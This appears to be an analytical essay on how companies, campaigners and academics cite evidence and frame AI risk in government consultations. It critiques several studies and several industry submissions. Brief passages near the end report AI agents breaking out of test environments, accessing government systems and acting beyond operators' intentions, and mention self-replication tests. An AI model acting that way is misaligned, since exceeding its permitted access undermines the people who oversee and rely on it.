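| Group | Research citations to own work | Of these, preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 40.3% (462 of 1,146) | 38.5% |
| Businesses | 15.6% (117 of 748) | 64.1% |
| Government bodies | 15.6% (27 of 173) | 18.5% |
| Civil society organisations | 13.7% (179 of 1,302) | 48.6% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.6% (7 of 443) | 28.6% |

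Tran and colleagues write that businesses cite their own research more often than other groups do, and connect this with information capture, but their own figures show that universities do so far more often. Businesses stand out for citing their own preprints, which make up 64.1% of their research self-citations, so officials often get a company's research before anyone outside has reviewed it. The researchers present this as a lead for further work, and it rests on only 75 citations.

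The measure is also rather imprecise. It counts as self-citation when a law professor cites a computer scientist at the same university whom she has never met, but not when a company cites an academic paper it paid for, unless one of its employees is an author. The second case most worried the researchers who studied tobacco and food companies.

### What a count of citations misses

Lauber and colleagues examined a much smaller set, the 26 food industry submissions to the World Health Organization, but checked who had funded each source. Only ten of the submissions cited any evidence for their factual claims. Of the 39 sources that the researchers could identify, the industry had funded 13 and had links to another 13, while nine were clearly independent. Thirteen of the funded or linked sources had appeared in academic journals. Only four of those clearly declared a conflict of interest,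 and three declared that there was none.

Counting citations can make a respondent look more conscientious than it is. The International Council of Beverages Associations, which represents soft-drinks producers, sent some of the longest submissions with the most references, but it also made the six claims that misrepresented independent research.

The same problem appears in academic papers. In their AI study, Tran and colleagues cite a food study by Lauber and colleagues for the finding that industry commenters referred to their own evidence more often than other commenters did. But Lauber and colleagues examined only industry submissions and state that they made no comparison with anyone else. Neither this mistaken reference nor the one for the 66% figure affects the results of the AI study, but a program that counts citations would record both as ordinary references to research.

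Research on other industries does include the missing comparison. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* covers 57 submissions on e-cigarette rules in New Zealand. Health organisations cited an average of 9.6 peer-reviewed sources per submission, and industry organisations cited 2.1. The gap is in the same direction as the one between civil society and business in the AI comments. These figures are also counts, so they don't show how faithfully either side used its sources.

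Checking all 26,540 AI citations by hand would take years, but someone could apply the food researchers' method to a random sample from each group. Tran and colleagues have already paired each citing sentence with its source, which would make this easier.

### Do the results count against information capture?

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traces the problem to the lack of limits on what people can send to an agency. Appeal courts restrict the length of briefs, which forces lawyers to choose their best points, but an agency has to consider everything it receives. The work of reading it falls on officials and other groups, not on the sender. Court rulings also encourage commenters to send too much rather than too little.

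As the material piles up, groups with little money can't keep up and drop out. That leaves the agency with one well-funded side, which can also threaten to sue. Older theories of capture assume that officials want campaign contributions or a future job in the industry. Wagner argues that this process can capture an agency even if its officials resist, and without anyone intending it.

Tran and colleagues find that businesses do not cite more than other groups. They therefore see little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with information. The AI comments also look less lopsided than those in some other fields. Businesses wrote about 27% of the 2,664 comments, although trade associations add to industry's share. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study of US air pollution standards for over 100 industries,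 industry supplied about 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%.

The result is a weak test of the theory. Wagner is concerned with the total volume of material and the effort needed to process it, but the regression holds length constant. If companies sent ten times as many pages as campaigners, but comments of equal length had the same number of citations, their rate ratio would still be 1. Citations also don't measure technical difficulty. Twenty pages of engineering detail without footnotes could take a small charity more work to answer than a page of links to news stories.

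A study of comments would also miss other contact between groups and agencies. Wagner describes a barrage that includes telephone calls, meetings, follow-up memos and appeals. In the air pollution study, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule before the agency published a proposal, and public interest groups had 0.7. Many AI dockets are requests for information, which leave no rule to challenge in court, so the threat of a lawsuit, one of the main pressures in the theory, is absent.

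Wagner also counts secrecy as a way to make other people's work harder. In AI, secrecy may matter more than excess information. A developer that keeps its test results private does not need to overwhelm anyone with information, because neither officials nor critics can check its claims.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their counts using roles defined by Roger Pielke, who writes about science and politics. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to the framework, Pielke defines an issue advocate as someone who tries to reduce the scope of choice, often to a single preferred outcome. An honest broker tries to clarify or expand the options, much as a travel website lists flights without telling the user where to go. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy.

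Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which policy options a comment endorses. They treat the number and variety of a commenter's sources as a sign of its capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence. However, they write that civil society organisations "are acting as honest brokers" because these groups cite every type of source often and favour none. They also see "clear evidence" that businesses are acting as issue advocates.

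Citing many types of source does not make a group an honest broker in Pielke's sense, because the sources can all support a single outcome. A campaign group that wants the government to license all large models could cite a news story about a cyberattack, a preprint in which a model broke into a test network, a government report on the risks and a statute that already licenses another dangerous technology. A company could cite nothing and still meet Pielke's definition by setting out, from its own experience, the costs and benefits of voluntary testing, compulsory testing and licensing.

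Partisans cite research selectively. Tran and colleagues mention a study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang of US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main parties. It found that only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both.

Heavy citation could even be a sign of what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert hides a political preference behind seemingly neutral science. A campaign group that openly asks for licensing isn't doing this. But it isn't an honest broker either, at least as The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* describes the role, because it has a stake in the outcome, as do most organisations that write to a government.

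4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* describes the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who openly works for some interests but tries to help solve a shared problem instead of narrowing the options. This role might suit the better campaign groups and companies. To find such commenters, a researcher would need to record which options each comment discusses and whether it cites any evidence against its own recommendation.

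Officials may not need every submission to be balanced. Pielke notes that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary because advocacy groups together cover the available choices, and that committees usually make better honest brokers than individuals do. An official who reads one-sided comments from several sides may still see most of the options, but this is less likely if one side can't afford to take part or if only one side has the relevant data.

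### The EU and the UK

Tran and colleagues' figures cover only the United States. The EU research they review examines what respondents wanted, not what evidence they cited. For example, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) studied the preferences of companies and other non-state groups on EU AI regulation. *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions* gives a UK count from outside AI. When the Mayor of London consulted on limiting junk food advertising across the city's transport network, 16 of 27 submissions from commercial organisations cited no evidence about advertising.

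Repeating the AI study in Europe would require rewriting parts of its software, which recognises citations to US statutes and regulations and identifies government documents by web addresses ending in .gov or .mil. It would probably classify a link to the EU's AI Act as "website". The consultation format would also affect the results, because many EU consultations use a questionnaire, and people who tick boxes have less reason to cite anything than people who write a ten-page letter.

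## How do companies, campaigners, academics and individuals frame AI risk?

Two submissions can report the same test accurately and still lead an official to opposite conclusions, because each writer also chooses which risk to name, who should deal with it and what would count as a solution. These choices make up a frame, which a count of citations cannot show. Schiff writes in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* that policy actors promote frames strategically, and that the most prominent ones in US AI policy concern the economy, geopolitics and ethics.

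Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network. A cybersecurity firm might present the result as a warning about foreign hackers and ask the government to pay for better defences. A campaign group might treat the model as an unsafe product and ask for compulsory testing by its developer. An investor might say that breaking into networks is already a crime and that the police should catch whoever does it. All three can do this without removing a caveat or changing a number, so an official who checks their submissions against the test report would find no errors. But the frame affects which technical claims seem relevant. For example, whether developers can test models reliably hardly matters if the proposed response is to punish criminals.

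Wording alone can have some effect on which policies people favour. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024), a talk on political language about AI, describes a Stanford experiment in which about 500 people read local crime reports containing identical statistics. Some reports described crime as a beast and others as a virus. Readers of the beast version leaned towards more police and prisons, while readers of the virus version were more likely to favour social reform. The participants were members of the public, however, and officials who read submissions for a living may be harder to sway.

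### Who replies and who does not

The mix of frames in a consultation depends on who takes part, which varies widely. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in the US, Australia and Colombia. In the US, the NTIA asked for views on open-weight models in 2024 and received 326 replies. Individuals wrote 241 (74%), 81 of them anonymously. Firms sent 30, universities and think tanks 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations nine. In Australia, individuals wrote only 36% of the 447 submissions the government published from its 2023 consultation. Colombia's science ministry accepted comments for just over a week and heard from 73 people, more than half of them academics.

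The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It advertised the request mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the Federal Register. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the respondents were insiders. That is hard to reconcile with the 74% who wrote as individuals, unless "insider" includes anyone who already had a stake in open models. Many of the individuals probably did, since the anonymous ones strongly favoured open-source AI.

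Far fewer than 1% of people in each of the three countries replied, so the most common frame in the submissions may be rare among people who didn't hear about the consultation or didn't care enough to write.

### The European Union

The EU's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper used a questionnaire, which makes the groups easier to compare. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) started with all 1,216 replies and removed 460 that did not identify the type of respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. This left 505 organisations, about 40% of them businesses or business associations.

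The researchers built two scores from items that respondents rated from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The concern score averages the answers to six questions about whether AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. The strictness score averages the answers to six questions about mandatory requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and liability and safety rules.

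| Group | Concern about AI | Preference for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less concerned than every other group and wanted looser rules. The gap in concern is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Still, businesses on average rated mandatory requirements above "important". The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The predicted concern of a business was about 4.1 where that sector was weakest and about 3.8 where it was strongest.

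The written comments show the difference in framing more clearly than the scores do. Two business respondents saw the danger as lying partly in regulation itself. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation put more emphasis on concerns than on opportunities, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, an NGO that works with undocumented migrants, named policing and immigration control as the areas where AI threatened rights, and wanted an outside body to check compliance.

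High scores may also hide disagreement. A company and a trade union can both tick 5 for human oversight even if the company means that an employee glances at the output and the union means that an employee can overrule it. The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders* reports that groups in the EU's consultations on digital services and markets understood terms such as "self-regulation" differently. None of the Commission's six questions about concerns deals specifically with cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control over advanced systems, so the scores cannot show which groups worried about those in 2020.

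Technology companies scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, although the evidence for this gap is weak (p < 0.10). On strict rules they averaged 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be chance. Tallberg and colleagues infer that technology companies want rules as strict as other businesses do, possibly because they value predictability. But with only about 52 technology respondents, the lack of a reliable difference doesn't show that the two groups agree.

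Many respondents also attached position papers. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, analysed 326 of the 440 papers. Lake wrote fixed word-matching rules to sort sentences into themes such as fundamental rights or innovation, then used a clustering algorithm that grouped papers with a similar mix of themes into six clusters. The largest focused on standards, certification and risk assessment, and included papers from companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. NGOs made up 43.5% of a cluster focused on rights, and companies and their associations made up about 70% of one focused on legal certainty and workable compliance.

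Lake concludes that the debate did not divide simply into industry and civil society. That seems right, although an organisation's type is still a good guide to which cluster its paper belongs to. The rules matched only about 9% of sentences, and they are better at detecting a subject than a position on it. In Lake's example, the claim that documentation requirements harm innovation without improving accountability could count as being about innovation or accountability, but Lake put it under a third theme, proportionality.

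### The United States

The largest US dataset comes from the White House's 2025 request for information on its AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the 10,068 replies into six worldviews:

- Accelerationists want fast development and see regulation as an obstacle.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability from the organisations that build and use AI.
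- Open AI innovators want developers to share models and data.
- Safety advocates put long-term and catastrophic risks first.
- Public interest AI supporters care most about rights, consent and who benefits.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition with other countries.

The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign each reply a primary and a secondary worldview and to sort its sender into one of three groups. After discarding 485 replies as vague or off-topic, they had 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which includes venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "civil society". They also read 45 submissions closely.

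#### How far can the labels be trusted?

Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on worldviews about 85% of the time. Two models can misread a comment in the same way, so their agreement does not show that the labels are correct. The researchers corrected a few mistakes by hand but report no test against a sample labelled by people. Tran and colleagues did test their citation software this way.

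The 85% agreement rate is also difficult to interpret because each reply has two labels and the paper does not define a match. Two models choosing at random would agree 60% of the time if one shared label was enough, but about 17% of the time if only the primary labels counted, which would make 85% much more impressive. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to reduce errors, so the figure describes an earlier version of the method, and only Gemini labelled the full set.

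Some of the model's instructions probably shaped the results. One was to choose "National Security Hawk" when a comment emphasised American AI leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest. The White House had asked for comments under an executive order about American leadership in AI, so a writer who repeated the government's language out of politeness could end up with this label. Another instruction listed sixteen companies as Big Tech but left out Apple and Nvidia, which the paper names as Big Tech. The model would have counted any comment from either company as Small Tech.

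The biggest problem is the "civil society" group. It contains individuals, charities, universities and local governments, but also every trade association and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan. A reply from the US Chamber of Commerce therefore counts as civil society. Individuals are so numerous that a chart of "civil society" worldviews mostly describes private citizens. Carvão and colleagues' central finding is a gap between industry and civil society, and for organisations that finding depends on the close reading. They also call the replies "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but the respondents were self-selected, so the replies cannot be representative.

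The labels show roughly what people wrote about, but they are too uncertain for exact shares or for comparing groups as small as the 16 Big Tech companies. The data are public, so someone else could have two people label a few hundred replies from each group and measure how often the final prompt produces the correct label.

#### Divisions within industry

The 45 submissions that the researchers read themselves are better evidence about companies, although the researchers picked them and mostly chose well-known organisations. Nearly all the companies wanted the US to lead in AI and disliked having different rules in each state. Beyond that they disagreed about what the main danger was:

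| Part of the industry | Main danger | Who should act | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (frontier laboratory) | A patchwork of state rules that slows US developers | Federal government | National rules that override state laws |
| Anthropic (frontier laboratory) | Hostile states stealing or misusing powerful models | Federal government and the laboratories | Export controls, better security, model testing |
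| Microsoft and IBM (enterprise suppliers) | Customers who do not trust AI enough to use it | Developers and the businesses that use their models | Documentation and voluntary standards |
| Meta (open-weight developer) | Losing ground to China | Federal government | Support for open models and no export controls on them |
| Andreessen Horowitz and True Ventures (investors) | Compliance costs that hurt start-ups | Federal government | Punish harmful uses and limit developers' liability |

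Anthropic and Meta both argued from national security but reached opposite conclusions about open models. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine the whole export control system. Meta argued in effect that such restrictions would weaken the US, because other countries would build on Chinese models instead. IBM instead defended open models by arguing that more people can inspect them to find and fix flaws.

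Carvão and colleagues observe that positions follow business models, and this is a good example. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so a restriction on exporting weights would do little harm to its business. Much of the harm would have fallen on Meta, which then published the weights of its main models. But this doesn't prove that either company was insincere. People may keep their weights private because they already worry about misuse, so the belief may come before the business model.

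The smaller technology companies were also divided. Cloudflare wanted open-source models to be transferred freely around the world. CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity, warned that AI had already given unsophisticated attackers the abilities of a nation state. ServiceNow asked for "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards", and Johnson & Johnson, a healthcare company, used almost the same phrase. Both may have borrowed it from a common source, such as a trade association's draft, in which case officials should be careful about counting them as two independent opinions.

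Businesses also disagreed about copyright. The Association of American Publishers urged the White House to reject "Big Tech's calls for sweeping exceptions to copyright". Publishers sell the material that AI developers want to train on, so a study that grouped all companies together would produce an average position that neither side holds.

Anthropic used a security argument even when asking for electricity. Just Security reports that the company requested 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise move training to authoritarian countries, where others could steal their technology. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as the industry's most vocal safety advocate, but this request would suit any company that trains large models.

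A short label can also distort a submission in the same ways that a submission distorts research. Carvão and colleagues write that Anthropic advocated mandatory evaluations of models for dangerous capabilities, but in the sentence they quote, Anthropic makes the requirement conditional, applying "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks. They also list Intel as a safety advocate because it recommended secure hardware and privacy techniques, although they define that worldview in terms of catastrophic risk. They report that Amazon saw open models as a vulnerability, but the words they quote are about using AI to improve cyber defence.

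#### Campaigners, academics and individuals

Civil rights groups described harms they said were already happening. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights listed wrongful arrests, refused loans and worse healthcare, and wanted legally enforceable audits for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, focused on government purchases of AI for policing and surveillance. It asked agencies to let the public comment before they buy, partly to "weed out bogus products". These groups placed much of the responsibility on the agency or company that uses the system, while Anthropic's submission concentrated on developers and foreign adversaries.

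These examples do not represent all campaigners. Carvão and colleagues also read the submission from the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for rules against catastrophic risk, but they do not describe its content. The only safety advocates they discuss are Anthropic and Intel, so a reader could wrongly conclude that campaign groups care about discrimination and only companies care about catastrophe.

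Academic submissions also differed from one another. A group at Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation warned that AI could "manufacture consensus" and manipulate voters. The Association of American Universities and a similar body for public universities accepted the government's emphasis on competitiveness and asked for closer cooperation between universities and industry. Their members could gain research money from that, so they are interested parties too.

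IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by a privacy professionals' association, counted about 755 replies from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, and reports that nearly all the individuals raised copyright. Some organisations backed the administration's focus on innovation, while others wanted more federal guardrails. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 replies, all in their civil society group, to which Gemini assigned no valid second worldview. Many of these replies described AI training as theft. They also raised fears of job losses and environmental damage, and few mentioned any benefits.

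Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, studied the same consultation with topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found that individuals had strong concerns about AI's effect on life, while other groups were more concerned with how AI develops. They also compared the topics with those in the final Action Plan. Topic modelling is poor at telling support from opposition, so it could not by itself show that individuals were hostile.

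Three teams using different methods found that individuals and organisations wrote about different things. This agreement makes the finding more reliable than any of the worldview percentages, and the finding does not depend on how a model separates two similar labels. The number of independent judgements in the 9,000 replies is less clear, because people who join a campaign often copy its wording.

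The difference also limits what an official can learn about technical risk from a large consultation. Someone who writes that a company trained a model on her drawings without permission is describing a harm she knows about, but an official can learn little from her letter about whether the model could help a hacker.

### The United Kingdom

There is much less evidence for the UK. No one seems to have measured preferences or frames by group in UK consultation replies, as Tallberg and colleagues did for the EU. The Government summarised the 400 or so replies to its 2023 White Paper in its published response, but it has an interest in how it presents comments on its own proposal. *Who's at stake?* questions what claims to have consulted "stakeholders" mean in UK technology policy documents. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey examine AI consultations in the UK and Canada and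 describe the role of researchers and experts in them as often ambivalent.

Stone compared about 300,000 words of text from the EU, the UK and the US. Much of it came from committee hearings, and social media comments represented the public. Stone sorted its metaphors into 22 "narrative frames". Industry speakers consistently described AI as a race, especially in the US and the UK. Civil servants described it as a journey. Campaigners and academics used many different metaphors, including war, ecosystems and building.

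In Stone's analysis, calling AI development a race implies that it is already under way, that winning is good and that the public should support its champion. This framing allows for rules that keep the race fair but leaves out the question of whether to race at all. Campaigners who talk about war raise the stakes without naming an enemy. Stone argues that the public then imagines a hostile foreign state, which makes the industry's request to support a national champion sound sensible.

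Stone offers little evidence for this explanation. In the talk, Stone gives no counts by country or group and does not report whether a second person would have classified the metaphors the same way. Stone infers from industry's consistent language that companies choose it deliberately. They may well do so, but people who work in the same business and read the same briefings could also adopt the same metaphors without planning to.

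Stone's own example suggests that a metaphor is a poor guide to the policies a speaker wants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US judiciary committee that companies were racing to be first, then asked for testing and auditing at regular checkpoints.

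## How are AI capabilities and dangers overstated or played down?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the House of Lords inquiry into large language models that the AI industry had already solved one of the main problems behind calls for safety rules. The claim was false, as a partner at the firm later admitted. Few cases are this clear, and more often a writer leaves out a range or a comparison, which readers can notice only by checking the source.

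### The "black box" claim

A large model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and a person can read all of them without learning why the model rejected a loan application or invented a court case. People call such a system a "black box". Andreessen Horowitz noted that advocates of safety rules often bring up this opacity, then wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It concluded that the integrity of open-source models was assured.

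Most people who know Andreessen Horowitz's sentence about opacity know it from the firm's critics, who tend to quote it alone. The firm's case in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* also covers academic research and competition with China.

Researchers who study the inside of models disputed the claim with good reason, because much of their best work at the time was on very small systems. In October 2023, for example, a team at Anthropic separated part of a language model's internal activity into patterns that people could interpret, but the model had only one layer, compared with dozens in commercial models.

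A fair summary would have been that researchers had begun to explain parts of small models. Andreessen Horowitz dropped the hedges, extended the claim to every model and cited no specific research that an official could check. Its conclusion would not follow even if the supposed finding were true, because someone can understand exactly how a model works and still find it unsafe.

The same wording appeared in a letter to President Biden that the firm made public in November 2023. The signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the firm's founders. When the journalist Garrison Lovely raised the sentence in June 2024, Carmack replied that he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded that the claim was wrong.

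Carmack's explanation suggests that he was careless, but it does not establish who wrote the sentence or whether that person believed it. It also shows how a joint letter can mislead. An official might have assumed that every famous signatory had vouched for each technical claim, when at least one had not checked the text.

The sentence filled a gap in the wider argument for open-weight models. Supporters often compare them with open-source software, which people trust partly because anyone can read the code and look for flaws. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, drew on the history of open-source software in its comment to the NTIA (CDT, 2024). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 statement from the chipmaker NVIDIA, does the same. The comparison works well for benefits such as lower costs and a shared base for other people's products, but less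 well for safety, because publishing a model's weights does not make them readable the way source code is.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still described AI systems as opaque and used the phrase "black box". The committee was summarising evidence it had heard, and politicians are not authorities on how models work internally, but its description is some evidence that the problem had not been solved three years earlier.

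### Biological weapons and a missing comparison

Supporters of restrictions on open-weight models have also claimed more than their evidence supports. Several policy papers in 2023 warned that such models could help people make biological weapons, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. That November, a pseudonymous essayist, 1a3orn, checked one paper's references for this claim. The best were Anthropic's statements about its own tests, and nobody outside the company could see the data. Most of the rest led back to a single classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training had an hour to question chatbots.

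No group of students attempted the same task with only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Researchers call this "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already have. If a student could have found the same information online in the same hour, releasing the model would make little difference to the danger.

The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss a dangerous subject with beginners, but the warning to policymakers was that open models would make dangerous people more capable. Citing the exercise as evidence for that warning broadens the claim and presents an unmeasured effect as a finding.

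Defenders of the warning reasonably replied that their main concern was future models, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. If governments wait for proof of uplift, they may get it after the dangerous model is already on thousands of computers. The missing comparison also did not show that uplift was zero. But these are arguments for caution under uncertainty, and the papers could have made them openly without relying on the classroom exercise.

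Better studies soon followed. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans they wrote with the internet alone. OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants the same month. People who had GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher than people who had only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance. A trial that small can easily miss a modest effect, so a company that cited it as proof of safety would be overstating the result.

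By mid-2025 the leading developers had become more worried about biological misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that it would help a beginner cause biological harm. Both described the safeguards as a precaution and did not claim to have proved that their models would help beginners in this way.

In a randomised trial that summer, 153 beginners attempted real laboratory work over several weeks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with AI models did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

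The 2023 papers therefore overstated what anyone knew at the time. It is harder to decide whether they overstated the danger. The comparisons with internet search suggest small effects, but the most recent of them tested models that are now more than a year old, and people other than laboratory beginners might also misuse a model.

A danger claim can also reach officials with almost no source. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that a former OpenAI researcher relayed to British MPs an Anthropic employee's figure of 5% for the chance of AI plotting against humanity. The figure may be a sincere judgement from someone who knows the technology well, but it rests on that person's authority rather than on a test. The employee was also not there to explain to MPs what counts as "plotting" or how many years the figure covers.

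### "Actual" and "speculative" risk

In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, asked the EU to separate "actual" risks from "speculative" ones. Campaigners make similar arguments. CDT, for example, warned the NTIA that broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks" might undermine democratic values.

The request is partly reasonable, because officials have limited time and people who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system are suffering now. But "speculative" can mean that nobody has explained how the harm would come about, that tests have not found the necessary capability, or simply that the harm hasn't happened yet. A nuclear war between two great powers is speculative only in the last sense, and governments plan for it anyway. A submission that uses the word without explaining it can make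 an untested risk sound like one that somebody has examined and dismissed.

Reports of real incidents can strengthen the evidence for a risk, as they have for the danger that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) do harmful things that nobody asked for. In 2024 the evidence was mostly theoretical arguments and artificial tests. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

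By an ordinary standard, that risk became a reality in the summer of 2026. Someone who wanted to keep calling it speculative could reply that the real worry was always humanity losing control of AI altogether, which has not happened. A campaigner could describe the incidents as "loss of control" without mentioning their limited scale. Both would be changing the scope of the claim to get the label they want.

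A more useful submission would state in advance what would change its author's mind. For cyberattacks, this might be an independent tester seeing a model take over a well-secured network without help. An official could then check whether it had happened, and nobody could redefine the risk afterwards.

The harder disagreement is about what to do while evidence is missing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. CDT wanted evidence before the government restricts a model. With no evidence either way, an official would block the release under the first rule and allow it under the second.

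The choice should probably depend on whether a mistake is reversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so officials can wait longer for evidence about it. They cannot wait as long when a model's weights are published, which strengthens the case for asking the developer to provide evidence first. Officials would still need to decide how much evidence is enough, because a sufficiently strict official could use the same rule to block every open model.

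The UK has no official definition that separates "actual" from "speculative" AI risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. Until someone sets thresholds, submitters can use "actual" and "speculative" in whatever sense suits their argument.

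### What OpenAI told the Lords

OpenAI was due to give oral evidence to the Lords inquiry in 2023 but sent nobody. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair expected the company to honour its commitment before the inquiry ended. OpenAI sent written evidence on 5 December. It had published a safety report on GPT-4, called a system card, that March. Readers can therefore compare what OpenAI told the public about its main model with what it told Parliament.

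The Lords asked how credible catastrophic risk was, and whether there were credible warning indicators for the next generation of models. OpenAI replied by describing its testing before release, its voluntary commitments, a $10 million safety fund it supported with other companies, and a new team that would write a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities. It gave no estimate of the risk and no test results. Its closest answer to the second question was that the scientific measurement of such risks was "still nascent".

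The system card also contained early indicators of the kind the Lords had asked about. An outside team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective at doing so. OpenAI also reported that the model could save time for people looking for dangerous information that was public but hard to find, and that its tendency to make things up limited its use in cyberattacks.

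OpenAI left out reassuring results along with worrying ones, so it was not simply playing down danger. Its staff may have thought that tests from March were weak evidence about future models. But the Lords had asked for evidence of risk, and OpenAI described its good practices instead. The Lords had to rely on OpenAI's authority, although the company could have cited its own findings.

One claim in the submission is also broader than its source. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had cut the time for "some safety processes" from months to hours, directly after a sentence about preparing for catastrophic risks. The linked article is about content moderation, or deciding what users may post. Speeding up moderation is useful but isn't progress on catastrophic risk.

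OpenAI also hedged its claims about danger more than its claims about copyright. It wrote of "potential" catastrophic risks and of risks that models "may pose", but said without qualification that it would be "impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Some of the difference is probably honest, since the company knew more about its training data than about the odds of a catastrophe. But "impossible" is a strong word for something OpenAI gave no sign of having tried, and the claim supported its position in a dispute over who should pay for that material.

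### What Anthropic told the Commons

The 2026 Commons inquiry provides a similar comparison. Anthropic sent a letter after the committee had published *Guardrails for growth*, so the letter is not formal written evidence. Like formal evidence, though, it restates technical findings for politicians who want to regulate the company.

The findings came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and held about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The committee's chair then wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

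The figures that White left out appear in two summaries of the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| METR's finding | Anthropic's letter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Models likely improving at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks | The same, with the qualifier and the dates of the earlier period | None |
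| High uncertainty; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | No range | Drops a hedge |
| 1.4 times if the analysis includes other developers' models | No mention | Cites selectively |
| AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty | "A majority", with substantial uncertainty | Makes the number less precise |
| Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Anthropic removed confidential information | Omits how much |

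White's summary is fairly faithful by the standards of the tobacco and food submissions, and it keeps the phrase "well-specified tasks". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out the phrase and reports that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so the omission makes the claim broader.

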